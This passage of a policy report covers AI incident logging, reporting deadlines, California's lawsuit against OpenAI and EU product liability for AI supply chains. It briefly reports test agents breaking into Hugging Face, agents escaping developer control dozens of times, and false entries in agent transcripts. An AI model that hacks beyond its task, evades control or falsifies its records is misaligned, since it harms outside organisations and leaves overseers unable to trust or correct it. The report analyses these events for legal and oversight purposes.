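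Detailed logs also create privacy risks. If an agent worked in the hospital that uses the triage tool, its log could contain patients' notes, staff emails and passwords. A second copy of this data gives thieves another target and the employer a way to watch staff. The hospital could keep actions, times and approvals for years but encrypt the contents, delete them sooner and open them only after an incident. The retention period is hard to choose. The AI Act's minimum for the logs of high-risk systems is six months, but Anthropic disclosed the January incident at least seven months after it happened.

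Reading the logs is expensive too. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that price, examining the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic eventually scanned would cost more than $140 billion. This overstates the cost because METR's figure includes experiments and its transcripts were unusually long, but no company can study every transcript that closely. It has to screen them cheaply and examine only the suspicious ones, so a problem the screening misses may stay hidden.

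### Reporting duties and tests inside a company

The AI Act, the Code of Practice and California's SB 53 all require companies to report certain incidents.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority |
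| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with models that pose a systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | The incidents covered by Article 55 | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The same as under Article 55 |
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; for an imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |

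Article 73 will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The Code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. If the Code's five-day limit applied to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had until 25 July, although its first alert had come almost a month earlier. The deadlines therefore encourage companies to report incidents promptly but do little to make them detect incidents sooner, and a company that monitors its agents badly may have a later deadline than one that monitors them well.

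All these reports go to public authorities. None of the four rules requires the company to warn an organisation harmed by its agent, though other laws, such as data breach laws, may.

The rules also differ on tests inside a company. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI can argue that its test took place in a closed environment and that the model behind most of the attack was a prototype it never intended to release. The inquiries described earlier depend partly on whether the Commission accepts this argument.

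The Commission could reply that the test stopped being internal once agents were operating on another company's computers. This is sensible as policy but harder to fit to the text, because the Act's definition of real-world testing describes a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. The argument is stronger for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI also sells that model and a provider's duty to manage systemic risks continues when it runs another test. Any penalty for the break-in itself would also be difficult to impose, because the Commission's power to fine model providers began about three weeks after it happened.

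In the Philadelphia case, by contrast, the exemption would be hard to invoke, because Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 long before July and the task took place on the open web. But a false tip that led nowhere hardly counts as a serious incident under the Act.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and regularly send the state a summary. However, the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false entries in OpenAI's transcripts might meet the first condition, since the test was designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception, but it is debatable whether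 they show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for *public nuisance*, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim depends on SB 53's definition of an incident.

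Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. He also alleges, Xinhua reports, that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during testing, although it had told the public about only 27 such cases. Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company on 30 September. Unlike METR, which could ask only what OpenAI had agreed to answer, an attorney general can compel a company to respond.

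The two numbers are the most specific part of the case that OpenAI misled the public, but they are comparable only if they count incidents in the same way. If the larger number includes minor incidents, or incidents OpenAI found after its last public report, the gap is weaker evidence of dishonesty.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Anthropic's incidents support his claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't show that OpenAI took adequate precautions. If a state punishes the company that published the most detailed report, other companies may publish less.

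Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". Whether it was foreseeable is likely to be a central dispute. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that the law doesn't make people responsible for everything their human agents or machines do, and that responsibility depends on what they could foresee and which precautions they took. OpenAI can say that the flaws its agents exploited were previously unknown. Blycha and colleagues answer this kind of defence by arguing that a company has to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. That seems right for agents set to practise hacking, and the warnings of 27 June and 5 July make it harder to call the attack a surprise.

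California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from the alleged practices. It also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger, because California courts can count violations by the number of people affected. Even so, the orders would probably matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

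Fifteen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve its records, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. OpenAI's experimental model was a prototype for internal use only, although the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" it in July. The European dispute may depend on this distinction.

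### How often companies report their own incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of what their agents had done. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies disclose AI incidents in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In these filings, companies listed in the United States must by law describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important.

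The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model assigned each incident and each disclosed risk to one of 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of both. For the 1,901 incidents where the company had filed both before and after the incident, the researchers checked whether it had disclosed that type of risk.

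| Disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed after it? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk either before or after the incident. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. This figure covers only SEC filings, so it would not include a detailed report on a company's website, like OpenAI's.

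Disclosure depended strongly on the type of incident and the company's role. Filings to investors covered the relevant risk in 67% of incidents where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of those involving harm to society, such as disinformation. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, but in 24% of those where they only used it, although the companies using a system were closer to the people affected.

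Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies' filings record risks to the companies themselves more than harms to other people, and that fines could lead companies to report more of those harms. Their data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they didn't measure what each incident cost the company. Disclosure has improved, as the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

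Under this method, a vague warning about AI errors can count as disclosure of a specific failure, which favors companies. The undisclosed share would fall to 42% with seven types of risk instead of 24, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counted. A missing disclosure isn't necessarily a breach of the law, since one incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet.

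The incident databases rely on news reports, so they miss incidents that journalists never learn about and over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. The study also leaves out companies that didn't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

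## The EU Product Liability Directive: who pays when several suppliers are involved

California is suing OpenAI on behalf of the public, but someone injured by an AI system also needs money for treatment and lost income. If several companies built the system, the injured person first has to work out which to sue. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, settles much of this. Under both the directive and the 1985 law it replaces, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless, which lawyers call *strict* or *no-fault* liability.

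The new Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that companies first sell or put into use from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start date a day later, but the EU has corrected it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's alert *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

The 1985 law left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats all software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or as an online service. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

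A company can owe compensation as a manufacturer if:

- it develops the product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under its own name;
- it makes a component whose defect made the whole product defective; or
- it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If no liable company in the EU can be found, a distributor has one month to name one, or to name its own supplier. If it can't, for example because it kept no record of its supplier, it becomes liable itself.

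The directive uses the test for substantial modification in product safety law, such as the AI Act's. Where that law has no test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. An update or an AI system's continued learning can meet this test.

Manufacturers could previously argue that a defect arose after the sale. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply safety updates. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can update the product. The triage vendor could not escape liability by pointing out that the tool worked well until last month's update.

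### Disclosure, presumptions and defences

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is difficult to apply to AI because one wrong answer doesn't show that a triage tool is defective, and courts will have to decide how many errors people must accept. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. The directive's example is a smoke alarm, and a tool for spotting urgent patients seems similar.

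A patient who shows that her claim is plausible may ask the court to order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by restricting who reads them. The court can also make the company compile scattered data into a new document or present technical evidence in an understandable form.

Legal privilege kept Workday's bias tests secret in the *Mobley* case. EU courts must also respect privilege, but Reed Smith warns companies that many member states don't extend it to in-house lawyers. The applicants in *Mobley* had another problem, which was that the employers held the data, and claimants in Europe could face it too. A disclosure order under the directive covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a patient who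 sues only the vendor may never see the model developer's records.

Sometimes the court must presume what the patient would otherwise have to prove.

| The court presumes | If |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage |
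| A causal link | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the patient shows that what she cannot prove is likely |

The last row matters most for AI because it lets a patient succeed with less proof than national courts often require. She can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the AI system works. The second row covers products without the logging the law requires, although the AI Act's logging duty won't apply before December 2027.

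The company can rebut any of these presumptions or prove a defence. One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. What the company itself knew is irrelevant, so not testing does not help a vendor establish this defence. A component maker can also avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or from its customer's instructions.

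Suppose two vendors sell similar triage tools. The first has kept test results by age and sex, a version history and a log of each hospital's settings. The second has kept only the average accuracy. The second vendor may not be breaking a disclosure order, because it can't hand over results that never existed. But once the patient has shown that a defect is likely, the second vendor has little evidence to rebut the presumption. It also can't show that the hospital's setting or the developer's update caused the error, which it will need to do when the companies divide the compensation between them.

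Good records can also be used in court against the company that keeps them. A pre-launch test showing that the tool missed a fifth of heart attacks in older women would be strong evidence against the company. That gives companies some reason to record less. On balance, keeping records is still better, because a company that has recorded a fault can fix it before anyone is hurt.

### One patient and three organisations

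Suppose the triage tool is a medical device that uses a large developer's model through an online service. A setting from 1 to 10 controls how readily the tool marks a patient as urgent, and the vendor's default is 7. The hospital's urgent queue is always full, so a manager lowers the setting to 4. The manual permits this but advises against it for patients over 75. The eighty-year-old woman with nausea and tiredness waits three hours, and her heart attack does permanent damage. Her losses come to €300,000.

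| Organisation | Can she claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Yes, if the tool was defective, even if the fault was in the model |
| Model developer | Yes, if a defect in the model made the tool defective |
| Hospital | Only if it substantially modified the tool outside the vendor's control |
| Labelling contractor | Probably not, because the directive doesn't cover services as such |

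The hospital is unlikely to become a manufacturer by using a setting that the vendor built in and permitted, but it might if it retrains the tool on its own patients' data without the vendor's consent. The patient can still sue the hospital for negligence under national law, but she would then normally have to prove that the hospital was careless.

The vendor can't rely on the warning in its manual, because under the directive a warning does not make an unsafe product safe. Manufacturers must also allow for misuse that is foreseeable and not unreasonable, and a vendor that sells to crowded emergency departments should expect some of them to lower the setting.

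The error may have started with the contractor's labelling rule. If so, the vendor would have to compensate the patient and then try to recover the money under its contract with the contractor.

If the vendor and the developer are both liable, they are *jointly and severally* liable, which means the patient can demand the full €300,000 from either, though she can't collect it twice. If the vendor is bankrupt, the developer has to pay everything, even if its model contributed little. The hospital's mistake doesn't reduce what they owe her, although her own negligence could. The Florida jury, by contrast, made Tesla pay only a third of the compensation.

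### How contracts move the cost

Whichever company pays the patient can claim from the others under national law. Even if a court assigns half of the responsibility to the vendor, 30% to the developer and 20% to the hospital, their contracts can change what each finally pays. A *liability cap* limits what one company can claim from another, and an *indemnity* is a promise to cover another company's losses.

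| Contract between vendor and developer | Vendor pays | Developer pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | €150,000 | €90,000 | €60,000 |
| Vendor can claim at most €40,000 from the developer | €200,000 | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Vendor indemnifies the developer | €240,000 | €0 | €60,000 |
| Vendor indemnifies the developer but is bankrupt | €0 | €240,000 | €60,000 |

The patient receives €300,000 in every case, because no contract or national law can exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The companies can only shift the cost among themselves.

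The second row assumes that the vendor has paid the patient. If she had sued the developer instead, the cap alone would not have helped the developer, because it limits what the vendor can claim from the developer but gives the developer no claim against the vendor. A developer that wants protection in both situations also needs an indemnity, and the last row shows that an indemnity protects the developer only as far as the company that gives it can pay.

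A developer's terms of service may also prohibit medical use. The developer can enforce that term against the vendor but can't use it to exclude liability to the patient. It could still cite the term as evidence that nobody was entitled to expect the model to be safe for triage, though this argument would be weak if the developer knew its customer sold to hospitals. It could also argue that the defect came from the vendor's design.

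The directive lets a manufacturer agree not to claim money back from a small software company whose component it uses. In AI value chains, however, the model supplier is often a large company selling to a small one, so this provision won't help the triage vendor against the developer.

Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts specify who supplies safety updates and give them access to the information they need to defend a claim. The written agreements that the AI Act will require cover information and assistance, but not how the companies share the cost of an injury.

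### Losses the directive doesn't cover

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss aren't grounds for a claim by themselves. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can't claim lost salary under these rules. Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't do so after a break-in.

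*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia, shows how law other than product liability can compensate for a financial loss. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused him a refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

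The case was simple for the customer, who had dealt only with Air Canada, because the tribunal didn't need to know who had built the chatbot or the model behind it. It was also easy because the correct rule was on another page of the same website, whereas a patient in an emergency department has no such page to check the triage tool's answer against.

Software that an organisation uses only internally leaves a smaller gap in the directive's coverage than it may seem to. A hospital that builds a triage tool for itself counts as a manufacturer, even if its services are publicly funded. But if a consultancy ran its own AI system and sent the hospital only a written recommendation, the patient's claim might concern a service rather than a product.

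In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to close some of these gaps. It would have helped people sue for negligence, including over discrimination where national law allows such claims. Courts could have ordered both the providers of high-risk systems and the companies using them to disclose information about those systems. They could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Rejected job applicants therefore still depend on discrimination law and national rules of proof.

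### Which countries have passed the rules

Member states must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reported the following progress less than four months before that deadline.

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
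| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Other countries may also have acted since the summer. Austria had consulted the public on a draft, but its government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

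The delay matters because an EU directive doesn't by itself give one private party a claim against another. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient suing a private vendor would have to rely on existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws will also differ, although the directive allows little variation. Finland will continue to exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. The Finnish and Swedish drafts appear to make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult. Reed Smith points out that the directive does not expressly permit countries to do this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

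### For and against strict liability

According to the directive's preamble, no-fault liability is the "sole means" of adequately sharing the risks of modern production. The best reason to apply it to AI is that under negligence law, the patient would have to show which of several organisations was careless, and she knows less about their work than any of them. A manufacturer can insure itself and include the cost in its price. Being liable also gives it a reason to look for faults that no regulator has asked about. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

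Opponents worry about the cost, and the law firm Covington (2025) expects the directive to lead to more claims. A more basic objection is that courts count a product's harms but not its benefits. Suppose a triage tool catches 50 heart attacks a year that nurses would have missed and misses five that they would have caught. The vendor may have to compensate those five patients, with no reduction for the 50 the tool helped. If the cost drove the tool off the market, more patients would die.

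That could happen, but a hospital that values the 50 extra diagnoses should be willing to pay a price that covers compensation for the five. The rule is also less strict than its name suggests, because claimants must show a defect, and deciding whether an error rate is acceptable can come close to deciding whether the manufacturer was careful enough.

Strict liability therefore seems right for the vendor, which chose the tool's purpose and sold it to hospitals. The case is weaker for the developer, which may have to pay the full €300,000 even though a court would assign it only 30% of the responsibility. But if the vendor is bankrupt, a large developer whose defective model contributed to the injury can bear the loss more easily than the patient can.

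### What injured people need besides money

Compensation usually comes long after the injury. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm from an AI value chain: *recourse* (stopping the harm), *repair* (correcting it), *reparation* (compensating for it) and *prevention*. For the triage patient, recourse would have been a way to have a nurse reassess her while she waited. Repair includes treating her heart, and prevention means correcting the tool before it sends another patient to the wrong queue.

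The directive entitles her only to compensation. A disclosure order may help her find out what happened, but she cannot use the directive to have the tool changed or switched off.

Hopkins and colleagues base these distinctions on an analysis of the companies and people in AI value chains. They didn't survey patients, so their work doesn't show which response patients value most, but it helps explain why a payment may not lead to a repair. They argue that the relative power of the organisations in a chain affects which response an injured party can get, and that a product built around one model can be expensive to move to another. If the fault is in the model, the triage vendor may be unable to fix it or switch to another developer. A contract that limits the vendor's claim to €40,000 also gives the developer less financial reason to fix the model.
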